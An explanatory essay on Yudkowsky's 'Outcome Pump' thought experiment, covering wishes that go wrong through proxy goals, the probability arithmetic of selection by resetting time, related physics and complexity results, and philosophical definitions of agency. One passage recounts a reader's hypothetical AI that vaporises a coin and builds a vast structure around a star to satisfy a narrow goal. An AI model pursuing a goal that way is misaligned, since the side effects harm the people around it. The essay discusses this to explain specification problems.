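# The Outcome Pump: a thought experiment about selecting futures without a mind

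## What is the Outcome Pump, and where did the idea come from?

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary machine that resets time unless a particular outcome occurs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, introduced it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which he published on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2007. He used it to show how a request that sounds harmless can end in disaster. Stories about wishes that go wrong are very old and usually include a spirit who twists the wisher's words, but Yudkowsky's version has only a pocket-sized device.

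His simplest example is a coin. The user connects the device's sensors to the coin, specifies heads, and tosses it. Time resets if the coin lands tails and continues if it lands heads, so the user sees it land heads. The device can't bring about anything that breaks the laws of physics, and if the user specifies an outcome that is too unlikely, the time machine inside suffers a mechanical failure before the outcome occurs.

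### The burning building

A fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building. The user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, and nobody is close enough to hear a shout. But the user has an Outcome Pump.

The device does not take instructions in English, so the user has to build the request from what its 3D scanners and pattern-matching software can detect in the immediate surroundings. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders for the software to match. To include the rest of her body, the user relies on what Yudkowsky calls object contiguity, treating anything physically continuous with the matched part as the mother. The user then sets the probability of a reset to fall as the mother gets farther from the centre of the building, a distance the scanners can measure. The user cries "Get my mother out of the building!", for luck, and presses Enter.

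For a moment nothing seems to happen. The user looks around for a fire engine, or for some strong, fast runner who might carry her out. Then the gas main under the building explodes. The structure comes apart and the blast throws the mother's shattered body high into the air, where her distance from what used to be the centre of the building increases very quickly. (The device has a button for regretted wishes, but a burning beam falls on the user before the user can press it.)

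The equipment worked correctly. The scanners found the right woman, and she moved away from the centre faster than any firefighter could have carried her. The mistake was in the user's request. The user wanted her to survive, but asked for distance because it was measurable and usually accompanies rescue.

### What the device contains

Yudkowsky describes a device with four parts. Sensors register the surroundings, and pattern matching picks out the object the user means from their data. A rule he calls the "future function" gives each possible outcome a reset probability, the chance that the device undoes a future ending in that outcome. The time machine then resets with that probability. Only the future function can encode anything the user cares about, and at the fire the user put a single measurement into it.

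The device has no language, so the user's shout is only for luck. It has no feelings, and Yudkowsky says twice that it is not sentient. It also has no model of what the user wants. Even if the scanners could detect that the mother had stopped breathing, the reset probability would not change, because the user's function doesn't mention breathing. The machine has no stored methods to choose from and no representation of ladders, stairs or gas mains. The explosion was improbable, but ordinary physics allowed it all along.

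We need to define three terms before drawing much from the story. *Selection* means using a fixed test to keep some of the things that occur and discard others, without designing any of them, as a sieve does with gravel. *Planning* means representing possible actions and their expected results, then using those expectations to choose an action. A firefighter who thinks about the stairs, pictures them collapsing, and sends for a ladder is planning. An *agent* is a system that acts to bring about results it in some way represents. The firefighter is an agent and the sieve isn't, though people disagree about cases in between, such as a thermostat.

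By these definitions, the Outcome Pump only selects. Yudkowsky's own wording is a little less strict. When he varies the story so that the mother dies in a fall instead, he writes that the device "took a different path through time", as if it were a traveller choosing a road. This may be harmless shorthand, since English has few verbs for what a filter does, or Yudkowsky may have let some planning into the story without noticing.

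The central question is whether selection alone can produce a result that nobody wanted. If it can, an accident like the one at the fire requires neither ill will nor a mind that misunderstood its orders. If it can't, the story must contain a hidden planner, and the explosion illustrates the already familiar problem of bad planners.

### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky tells the story as part of an argument about wishes. The post opens with a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word wishes so carefully that they could not go wrong. The wisher asks for a body that heals "three sigmas faster than the average" (three standard deviations) and that no illness can disable for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. Yudkowsky thinks the project is futile, and his reason depends on dividing genies into different kinds.

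He describes three kinds of genies. A person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" to the first kind, no wish is safe with the second, and the third "aren't very powerful or intelligent". He puts the Outcome Pump in the second kind.

Yudkowsky argues that a genie would be safe only if it shared all the standards by which the wisher judges results. The wisher at the fire cares whether the mother lives, but also whether she is burned, whether the manner of her rescue terrifies her, and how it affects everyone else. If the family dog died fetching a fireman, that would be acceptable, though a rescue that spared the dog would be better. Yudkowsky also asks whether saving her would be worth the life of a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a fugue by Bach. He thinks a finite description would cover all such judgments, but it would be very long, and nobody can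 tell in advance which part of it a given wish will involve. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that already had all of that morality would need no wish, whereas the Outcome Pump has only the parts of it that the user manages to enter.

The device doesn't belong with the genies that lack both power and intelligence, because although it has no intelligence, it is very powerful. It can produce any outcome that physics permits, unless the outcome is so improbable that the time machine breaks down. This limit matters more than Yudkowsky's passing mention of it suggests. A device that failed whenever the outcome was rarer than one in ten would rarely produce anything strange or very useful. The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it can produce far less probable outcomes, which it does without any intelligence.

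When Yudkowsky says that "no wish is safe", he means that for any wish of real consequence that specifies less than a whole morality, the wisher cannot be sure the result will be acceptable. Taken literally, the phrase is too strong. Heads on an ordinary coin toss happens half the time anyway, and it's hard to see what could go badly wrong if someone wished for it. An unsafe wish may also still be better than no wish. One reader argued in the comments that if there were no other way to get the mother out, using the device would still be right, because the result might be worse than leaving her to burn but there would at least be a chance of a good one. The post doesn't rule this out.

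### The unfinished story

Ten months later, Yudkowsky described where the idea had come from in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), an autobiographical post about errors in his early thinking. Around 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence. With only those two cases to think about, he had made them into a dichotomy between natural selection, which blindly tries everything out in reality, and humans, who can look ahead and try things out in imagination. He says he remained attached to the human mind as his starting point for designing artificial ones.

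He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, a source he calls embarrassing. The plot involved "something like an Outcome Pump", a physical effect that acted across time and narrowly limited which outcomes were possible. It was neither a mind nor a form of evolution. Because it was only fiction, he felt free to work out its logic, which ran backwards. If event C has to happen, then so does an earlier event B that leads to C, and so does a still earlier event A that leads to B. In the fire example, the user specified only the distance, but the distance requires the explosion, and the explosion requires a spark.

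The plot device gave Yudkowsky a third example alongside human intelligence and natural selection. From the three he developed the general idea of an optimisation process, his term for anything, with or without a mind, that confines the future to a narrow region of what was possible. He first used the Outcome Pump as an example of steering without thought, and later to illustrate careless wishing.

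This account relies only on Yudkowsky's recollection. He warns in the same post that he is unsure of the order of events in those years, or even which year they happened, and that people who were present have already corrected him once. He declined to show anyone the unfinished story or reveal more of its plot.

### Thiotimoline and Lazy Adam

The idea of a machine or substance that forces the past to fit the future predates 2007. Another reader of the wishes post recalled a story, but not its title, in which a chemical had to get wet because of time travel. The description fits thiotimoline, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented. In 1947, as a doctoral student in chemistry, Asimov watched catechol crystals dissolve the instant they touched water and wondered about a compound so soluble that it would dissolve beforehand. In March 1948, *Astounding Science Fiction* published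 his spoof research paper, in which thiotimoline dissolves up to 1.12 seconds before anyone adds the water.

The closer parallel is a later piece, "Thiotimoline and the Space Age", which the same magazine, by then renamed, ran as a special feature in its October issue (Analog, 1960). Asimov wrote it as an address to an imaginary learned society. In it, researchers have linked 77,000 thiotimoline cells in a chain, stretching the warning from about a second to a day. Some of them try to cheat by waiting for the last sample to dissolve and then withholding the water. Some accident always wets the sample at the proper time, and the harder the experimenters try to keep water away, the more violent the accident is. Several attempts in the mid-1950s coincided with hurricanes striking New England.

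Nearly half a century before Yudkowsky's post, Asimov's thiotimoline piece described a fixed outcome reached by a path nobody would have chosen, with ruinous side effects and no malice behind them. Unlike the Outcome Pump, thiotimoline has no settings, because its chemistry fixes its one condition, contact with water. The reader in the comments suggested a way around this. Once the sample has dissolved, a person could resolve to pour the water only if the mother gets out of the building safely. Since water must come, her rescue becomes more likely, but so does a hurricane. Neither of Yudkowsky's two posts mentions Asimov, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

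The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar pattern, without any device, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a book chapter that grew out of a 2001 journal article. Under this assumption, a person should reason as if they were a random sample from all past, present and future observers. Bostrom tests it on Adam and Eve. They are the only two people, they can have a child whenever they decide to, and they know for certain that if they do, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple form a firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning.

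On ordinary evidence the chance of such a deer is, say, one in 10,000. Suppose that having a child would bring the total number of people who ever live to two billion. If the deer comes, there will only ever be two people, and Adam was certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't come, the chance that a randomly sampled person would be among the first two is one in a billion. Adam therefore has to weigh

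- deer: 1/10,000 × 1 = 10⁻⁴
- no deer: roughly 1 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

and the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that breakfast is on its way. Bostrom calls the case Lazy Adam. In a companion case Eve does the same with the past: she and Adam resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is already on top of a pack that he shuffled earlier that morning. The trick has a limit, much as the Outcome Pump has its breakdown point. To expect a deer on ten mornings running, Adam would have to intend something like 10⁴⁰ offspring.

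Adam's scheme resembles the Outcome Pump in that a person attaches a heavy penalty to every future except one, and then expects that one. But the time machine in the Outcome Pump changes what happens, whereas Adam's scheme changes only what he ought to expect. Bostrom argues that Adam, though perfectly rational given the assumption and what he knows, would almost certainly be wrong. An outside observer with the same facts about deer, who could not regard himself as one of the first two humans, would still put the chance of a deer appearing at one in 10,000. To settle what would really happen, Bostrom asks which possible world is most like the actual one, in its laws and its history up to that morning, except that Adam has formed the intention. In that world the deer are wherever they would have been anyway. To Adam, his resolve is a sign that a deer is coming, as a falling barometer is a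 sign of rain, but it does not influence the deer. Bostrom takes the remaining strangeness of such cases as a reason to move to a more general theory.

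## How does resetting time select one future over another?

Unlike Adam's resolve, the Outcome Pump changes what happens. The size of the change depends on two numbers for each outcome. The *natural probability* is the chance of the outcome with the device switched off. The *acceptance probability* is the chance that the device does not reset time after that outcome, which is one minus the reset probability.

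Suppose the device replays the same stretch of time until a run stands. Any one run ends in a given outcome with that outcome's natural probability, and then stands with its acceptance probability. The chance of both is the product of the two. If the run doesn't stand, time resets and the same chances apply again, so a reset delays the result without favouring any outcome. The final odds between two outcomes are therefore the odds between their products, and dividing each product by the total turns those odds into probabilities:

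final probability = (natural probability × acceptance probability) ÷ (the sum of that product over all outcomes)

The divisor is the probability that the device does not reset a given run. If that probability is one in 200, the device needs an average of 200 runs to reach one it does not reset. The derivation assumes that each run is an independent draw from the same natural probabilities, regardless of what makes the runs differ.

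### The coin and the money machine

In Yudkowsky's example, the reset probability is 99% if a coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. He says this changes the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The formula gives the same odds, since heads gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. These add up to 0.5, the chance that a run isn't reset, so the device needs two runs on average.

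Only the ratio between the acceptance probabilities affects the odds. If the user divided both probabilities by 100, the odds would still favor tails 99 to 1, but the device would need about 200 runs. The user would notice no difference unless the machine broke down during those runs.

Yudkowsky's other example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. He suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, and says that settings like these tend to produce the highest possible payout, even if the user doesn't know the maximum. The device therefore has a one in 100 million chance of keeping a $10 outcome and a one in 10 million chance of keeping a $100 outcome, which is ten times as likely. But if the machine naturally pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the final outcome is still 100 times as likely to be $10 as $100.

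The device reweights futures, and it maximises only if acceptance rises faster than natural probability falls. The table extends the example to four payouts, each naturally about a thousand times rarer than the one before. One future function rises tenfold at each step, as in Yudkowsky's example, and the other rises 10,000-fold.

| Payout | Natural probability | Acceptance (tenfold steps) | Final probability | Acceptance (steps of 10,000) | Final probability |
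|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | about 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 10⁻¹² | 0.09% |
| $100 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9% |
| $1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ | 9% |
| $10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001% | 1 | 90% |

With tenfold steps, the device goes through about 99 million runs to raise the chance of $100 from 0.1% to 1%. With the steeper function, it needs about 900 million runs and usually delivers the top prize. No acceptance probability can exceed 1, so a user who doesn't know how large the payouts get has to start very low to leave room for larger ones. That takes a great many runs, and something could break during any of them.

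### When the device breaks

The time machine fails if the wish is too unlikely. This rule follows from the same arithmetic if we treat a breakdown as one more way for a run to end. A run that ends in a breakdown always stands, because a broken time machine can't reset anything.

Suppose each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of granting the wish without being reset, and a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the machine. A breakdown is then a thousand times as likely as the wish, so the user gets the wish about one time in 1,000. Otherwise, the user is left with a broken machine and whatever else happened in that run, which is usually what would have happened anyway.

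The chance that the wish comes true is its probability per run divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of a breakdown per run. When the two are equal, the wish comes true half the time. As the wish becomes less probable relative to a breakdown, the outcome shifts gradually from near-certain success to near-certain failure. A user who didn't know about the resets would be baffled to find that a machine that breaks once in a million runs seemed reliable on modest wishes but broke almost every time on ambitious ones.

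People who thought about time machines as computers had noticed this limit before Yudkowsky wrote. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Time Travel and Computing* (1991) that some accident would always thwart an attempt to create a paradox, "perhaps one disabling your time machine". In a mailing list post about a time travel proposal, Hal Finney (2001) wrote that a computer built on time loops would eventually be limited by the reliability of the system.

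Faulty sensors are a subtler problem. The future function works on what the sensors report, so selecting strongly for an outcome also selects strongly for any error that looks like it. Suppose the sensors wrongly report the one-in-a-billion outcome once in ten million runs. The device accepts both false and true reports, and a false one is a hundred times as likely as the real outcome.

### Counting selection in bits

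The less likely the accepted outcomes are to occur naturally, the stronger the selection. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) describes how to measure this strength in bits. The method ranks the possible outcomes by preference, then adds up the probability, without any optimisation, of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that total.

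The Outcome Pump's future function ranks the possible outcomes, and their natural probabilities determine how many bits it takes to select among them. Forcing a coin to land heads takes one bit. An outcome with a natural probability of one in a million takes 19.9 bits, and one in a billion takes 29.9. If the device always accepts the specified outcomes and rejects all others, each extra bit doubles the average number of runs. A machine that breaks once in a million runs has about an even chance of producing a 20-bit outcome before it breaks. Well beyond 20 bits, each further bit roughly halves the chance of success.

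*How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong post, criticises this measure because nobody has said exactly what "a million random tries" means. This is a real problem when measuring a chess player or a company, since it isn't obvious what a random try at running a company would be. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, deals with it by assuming a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if nobody acted. The Outcome Pump has an obvious default, which is what would happen if the user left it switched off.

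Another complaint, from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post, is that the measure ignores the number of trials. This matters less for a device that works by trial and rejection, since the bits fix the average number of runs. A different reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. By Yudkowsky's measure, this comes to slightly less than one bit. The reader's arithmetic is right, but the example shows that bits measure only how small the target was, not what else happened on the way to it.

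### Repeated runs or one consistent history

The derivation treated a reset as another attempt. Yudkowsky's story gives a different account in a parenthesis. The physicists say that a future with a reset in it is inconsistent and never happens, so the user isn't killing any versions of themselves.

Yudkowsky set out both pictures five years later in *Causal Universes* (2012), by asking how a computer could simulate a world with time travel. If travellers can change the past, the computer saves a copy of the world every nanosecond. When someone goes back an hour, it loads the copy from that moment and continues from there. This erases the intervening hour, which Yudkowsky considers the same as ending that world and killing everyone in it. If instead there is a single history that never changes, the computer can't work forwards, because the world at eight o'clock depends on the world at nine,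 and vice versa. It can still list every conceivable history and discard those that break the rules. His example is a grid of sixteen cells that live or die according to fixed laws, except that one cell takes its state from the future. Over three ticks there are 2⁴⁸ candidate histories, about 281 trillion, few enough for a cluster of ordinary computers to check.

More than one history can pass the check, and consistency alone does not determine which one occurs. The natural assumption is that the remaining histories keep their original odds relative to one another. The probability that a future ends in a given outcome without a reset is the outcome's natural probability times its acceptance probability. If we remove every future that contains a reset and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, we get the selection formula again. Both readings give the same probabilities, though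 only one involves discarded worlds.

On the consistency reading, the user lives through a single run, in which ordinary causes immediately produce something very improbable. Philosophers have used an example from John Earman to argue about whether this would be an inexplicable coincidence. In the example, a rocket can fire a probe into its own past. It fires unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If everything works, the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't fire.

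Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, points out that this shows only that something always goes wrong, which is not a contradiction. She imagines 70 such rockets, with technicians pressing the launch buttons once a minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. Each of the more than 400 million attempts would end in a malfunction, perhaps a different one every time. The philosopher Paul Horwich found it implausible that mishaps would occur so reliably, and Huw Price agreed that time travel could be made to imply events of arbitrarily low probability. Ismael replies that failure is part of the description of a self-defeating launch, just as every one of her unsuccessful attempts to telephone her mother must fail.

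To make the coincidence harder to dismiss, Ismael adds a button that overrides the safety switch. When the button is down, nothing prevents the launch and the rockets usually work. When it is up, every launch goes wrong because of faults whose causes are unrelated to the button. She argues that even this pattern requires no hidden influence. Raising the button closes the loop, and inside a closed loop a launch can't happen unless a fault also happens. Someone who sees a launch can therefore infer a fault, as we infer a spark from a fire, except that the fault may come later than the launch.

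Switching on the Outcome Pump is much like raising Ismael's button. What happens next has a complete and ordinary causal history, so an investigator examining any single case would find nothing odd. The investigator would see the pattern only by comparing many cases with the device on to many with it off.

Physicists have written down rules for loops in time that work in the same way. General relativity allows paths through spacetime that return to their own past, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics* explains, though nobody has observed one. Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *Closed timelike curves via post-selection*, proposed a quantum theory of such loops based on postselection, which means keeping only the runs that pass a test at the end. Brun and Wilde's *Perfect state distinguishability and computational speedups with postselected closed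 timelike curves* (2010) sets out the steps:

1. Replace the loop with a pair of entangled particles, whose properties quantum mechanics ties together.
2. Let one of the pair interact with an ordinary particle outside the loop.
3. Keep only the part of the result in which the pair is back in its original entangled state.
4. Rescale that part so that its probabilities add up to one.

Keeping part of the result corresponds to acceptance, and rescaling to the division in the selection formula. A self-contradictory history has nothing left after the third step, so it cannot happen.

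Lloyd and colleagues tested the arithmetic on the grandfather paradox, using single photons. One property of the photon stood for a traveller moving forward in time, and another for the same traveller moving back. An adjustable optical plate served as a "quantum gun", which at full accuracy always flipped the traveller's state from alive to dead. Two records showed the state before and after the shot. Among the runs that passed the final test, the records differed with a probability of 0.01 ± 0.04, so within the measurement error the gun always misfired. As the experimenters made the gun more accurate, fewer runs passed.

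The team discarded the failed runs afterwards, which is an ordinary laboratory procedure, and no photon went back in time. The experiment confirms what this kind of selection would produce, but doesn't show whether such selection ever occurs in nature.

The physicist David Deutsch's older theory requires only that the overall mixture of states entering the loop match the mixture coming out. In his version of the paradox, the traveller succeeds. One who enters the loop alive emerges dead and one who enters dead emerges alive, so an even mixture of the two stays the same. A device built on Deutsch's loops need not obey the selection formula. In their longer paper, *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (2010), Lloyd and colleagues prefer their own theory but say that current knowledge can't settle the matter. They also note that anything that happens in one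 of their loops could happen in ordinary quantum mechanics with some probability, a restriction Yudkowsky also gave his device.

The two readings can differ even with the same formula. A machine that rewinds to the moment when the user presses Enter leaves everything before that moment unchanged. If nature deletes inconsistent histories, the deletion can also affect whether the user presses Enter at all. Suppose the user is equally likely to press Enter or not, and the wish has a one-in-a-billion chance of coming true. Histories in which the user doesn't press Enter keep their full weight of one half, while histories in which the user does keep half a billionth. The user would almost certainly drop the device or decide not to use it. In *Problems with modelling closed timelike curves as post-selected teleportation*, Ralph (2011) made a related objection to Lloyd and colleagues' theory, which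 lets signals reach times before the loop existed when the particle in the loop is entangled with others. Yudkowsky's story requires a past that is fixed up to the moment of the wish, which the repeated-run reading provides.

### Solving problems by discarding wrong answers

A device that only discards futures can still solve hard problems. Suppose we want to label each statement in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a set of labels is quick, but finding one that works may take a very long search. With an Outcome Pump, the user feeds random bits to a computer that evaluates the formula, and sets time to reset unless the formula comes out true.

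The computer evaluates one random string per run, and the string is almost always wrong. If there are 20 variables and one solution, only 1 run in 1,048,576 avoids a reset. In that run, the user sees a random string appear, and it is the right one. No part of the equipment has compared strategies or narrowed down the possibilities.

The device's reliability limits this use as it limits any other wish. With a breakdown rate of one in a million, the device solves the 20-variable problem about 49% of the time. With 30 variables and one solution, it succeeds about once in 1,075 attempts. If the formula has no solution, the device can only break down or accept an error, so the user learns very little from a breakdown on a large problem.

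Moravec described a very similar machine in 1991. His computer takes an approximate answer, improves it, and sends the result back in time to serve as the original approximation. The only stable possibility is an answer that the computer can't improve, and that answer appears as soon as someone switches the machine on. He wrote that such loops "make likely things that are otherwise nearly impossible", and proposed using them to find the shortest route through a list of cities.

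In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out which problems a quantum computer with postselection could solve efficiently. Here, "efficiently" means that the number of steps, not counting those in discarded runs, grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

He proved that they are exactly the problems in a class called PP, which computer scientists had defined in the 1970s without reference to quantum mechanics. A typical PP problem is to decide whether most possible combinations make a formula true. This looks much harder than finding one combination that does, because no single example proves the answer.

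Aaronson's method begins with a quantum state that covers every combination, each labelled true or false. Postselection reduces this state to a single quantum bit, whose two components are proportional to the numbers of false and true combinations. The method then postselects again, trying a range of weightings. If fewer than half of the combinations are true, one of the weightings brings the bit close to a particular target state. Otherwise, none of them does. For *n* variables, the procedure takes *n*(2*n* + 1) repetitions. With 20 variables, that is 820 repetitions, compared with more than a million combinations.

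As far as anyone knows, an Outcome Pump attached to an ordinary computer with random bits would be less powerful than one attached to a quantum computer. Aaronson notes that classical postselection gives a class between PP and the smaller class MA. That is still enough to solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Aaronson showed that several small changes to the laws of quantum mechanics would make postselection possible. He did not offer this as a plan for a machine, and suggested that anyone who finds such power extravagant could take it as part of the reason the laws are as they are. He also described "anthropic computing", in which people arrange to exist only if a computer produces the right output. If every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, the people who remain would find that their computer had solved the problem, while the discarded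 branches would also have had people in them. This method selects outcomes as the Outcome Pump does, but without a time machine.

*Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) describes postselection as computation with "free retries". In theory, the computation can use as many as it needs, even when success is exponentially unlikely. But each run of the Outcome Pump carries some risk of a breakdown or a false reading, so the total risk grows with each retry. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, the device would have to break down or misread its sensors less than once in about 10³⁰ runs to have a better than even chance of giving the right answer. Aaronson found a similar difficulty when one postselected computation depends on the answer to another. The later computation can magnify even a tiny chance of error in the earlier one without limit.

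## Is there an agent anywhere in the device?

An Outcome Pump has no mind of its own, but the future it selects may include planning, and an agent may have been involved in the setup. When attached to a computer, the device can find the only solution to a hard formula. Someone who saw only the answer might well suspect a hidden intelligence, but no part of the equipment compares strategies.

Yudkowsky says that the device is not sentient, but this doesn't settle whether it plans. A company has no feelings, yet it sets prices to make a profit. *Agency* in this debate usually refers to what a system does rather than whether it has experiences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for instance, adopts a definition based on behavior. The better reason to deny the device a mind is that none of its listed parts represents possible actions and their expected results.

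The selected future can include planning. If a fire engine arrives, the firefighters will think about stairs and ladders, and their plans will be part of how the mother gets out of the building.

The setup also contains an agent, the user, who wanted something and chose a way to get it. But the user planned only the test. Nobody planned the gas main explosion, which happened while the user was still looking around for a fire engine. This kind of story doesn't even need a user, since in Asimov's version the chemistry of thiotimoline sets the condition.

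That leaves the box itself, and the box together with its surroundings. Whether either counts as an agent depends on the definition.

### Agency as deliberation

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set a fairly strict standard with three conditions:

1. An agent must be able to create a world-model, an internal representation of the external world that includes the agent's own place in it.
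2. It must be able to use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions.
3. It must be able to reliably perform the action that maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

In one example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5. Walking scores −5 in rain and +5 otherwise, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. To work this out, the person copies the world-model for each option and imagines taking that option within the copy.

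The Outcome Pump fails all three conditions. Its scanners record where the mother is now, but not what might happen next. The device tests results one at a time, after they occur, so it never has two options to compare. It also does not reliably keep the best result. With Yudkowsky's settings for the money machine, it undoes all but one in ten million of the futures that pay $100.

The device counts as an agent under looser definitions. Adlam and colleagues describe the classification in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which ranks agents by sophistication. Simple reflex agents, such as thermostats, rank lowest because they apply fixed rules to whatever they currently detect. Goal-based agents, such as a robot taxi that compares routes before setting off, rank higher. The Outcome Pump belongs in the lowest group because it reads a distance and applies a fixed reset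 probability.

The biologist Michael Levin counts even a traumatic memory as an agent, because it maintains itself in the brain despite attempts to suppress it. The Outcome Pump does badly by that standard. A very ambitious wish makes the device's own breakdown the most likely result, whereas a planner with the same goal would look after its equipment.

### Goals as a way of describing behaviour

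The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. In the *physical stance*, we predict a system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we predict it by treating the system as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its actions. On this view, as a group of DeepMind researchers later summarised it, a system is an agent if its behaviour "can be usefully understood as trying to optimise an objective".

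The usefulness of the intentional stance for the Outcome Pump depends on what we are trying to predict. Someone who thinks of the device as "wanting" the mother far from the building will correctly expect her to end up far away, but will do worse at predicting the route. A rational agent takes the best available means, whereas the device reweights futures that were already possible. If we thought of it as "wanting" money, we would expect the largest payout, but in the earlier example with tenfold steps it delivered $10 about 99% of the time.

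Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system's behaviour. One is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the other is a goal that the system pursues, perhaps with occasional errors. (They call a system of the mapping kind a "device", which has nothing to do with the Outcome Pump.) Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates both as evidence comes in:

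probability that the system is an agent = G ÷ (G + M)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the goal descriptions taken together, and M is its probability under the mappings. The researchers tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each goal was one of the balloons. Each mapping specified a move for every one of 24 situations, so there were about 10¹⁴ possible mappings.

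Two of Dennett's examples show how the comparison works. Physics gives the better description of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The box in Yudkowsky's coin example is the same kind of borderline case. We can describe it as a mapping that gives a 99% chance of a reset after heads and 1% after tails, or as an agent that wants tails and makes a mistake one time in a hundred. The two descriptions assign the same probability to any given sequence of resets. If we compare only these two and give them equal weight at the start, the probability that the box is an agent stays at one half however long we watch.

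Nobody in the surviving future can observe the Outcome Pump's resets, because the only run on record is the one that wasn't reset. The device did nothing in that run, so an investigator who read its log would have no reason to mention a goal.

The result changes if we treat the box and its surroundings as one system. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about resets sees two wishes come true, each with a natural probability of one in 1,000. The description "whatever the user specifies tends to happen", with a 1% error rate, makes this nearly a million times as likely as ordinary physics does. A physical mapping could match that likelihood only by listing how every wish comes true in every kind of surroundings. Orseau and colleagues describe a similar case, a network that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but it's much easier to describe it as wanting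 to win than to list its connections.

### Would it behave differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, the DeepMind paper that summarises Dennett's view, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that actual behaviour alone can't rule out accidents. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would "adapt their policy" if their actions had different effects on the world.

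The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it may slip on ice, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes right because that finds the cheese 70% of the time, compared with 30% for going left. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse learned of the change, it would go left instead.

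The Outcome Pump fails this test. If an engineer rewired the time machine so that a reset no longer undid anything, the sensors would still read the same distances and the future function would still give the same reset probabilities. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat fails too, because it would behave the same way if its heater cooled the room instead. But they add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, a user who knew about the rewiring would change the Outcome Pump's settings, so the user and the device together are an agent.

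If we include the surroundings but not the user, the test gives a stranger result. Suppose we replace the mouse with a toy that goes left or right on the toss of a fair coin, and set an Outcome Pump to reset time unless the toy finds the cheese. By the selection formula, the coin sends the toy right 70% of the time if the cheese is on the right 70% of the time, and 30% of the time if the cheese is on the left that often. The coin therefore adapts to the location of the cheese, as the test requires, though less fully than the mouse, which always goes the better way.

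The ice also adapts to where the cheese usually is. When the coin sends the toy right, the toy slips 25% of the time with the device off. With the device on, it slips about 4% of the time if the cheese is usually on the right, and 75% of the time if the cheese is usually on the left. The definition as worded would therefore count both the coin and the ice as agents, along with the gas main in the burning building.

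This is probably a reason to distrust the test in such an odd setting, rather than evidence about ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test on related grounds. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in the mouse example when the diagram includes extra variables for the rules behind each event, but not when the diagram omits them, although the situation is the same. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. The coin would presumably score between an ordinary coin and the mouse on this measure.

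Scott Garrabrant describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future, a definition Kenton and colleagues also discuss. In an ordinary agent, this influence is indirect. For example, someone picks up an umbrella because they expect rain. In the Outcome Pump, the future literally affects the past, and the device lacks the model that Garrabrant's definition requires.

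### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised as one system, without trying to separate an agent from its environment. The whole is an *optimising system* if it tends to evolve towards a predictable target configuration, and a robust one if it does so from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances.

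The box and the building together qualify, but the box alone doesn't, because nothing in it moves towards a target. With the device on, the mother predictably ends up far from the centre. If someone had shut off the gas beforehand, the device would have selected a future in which she was moved some other way. The system is also easy to redirect, another property Flint considers, because the user only has to enter a different future function. It stops being robust when the outcome becomes less likely than a breakdown of the device.

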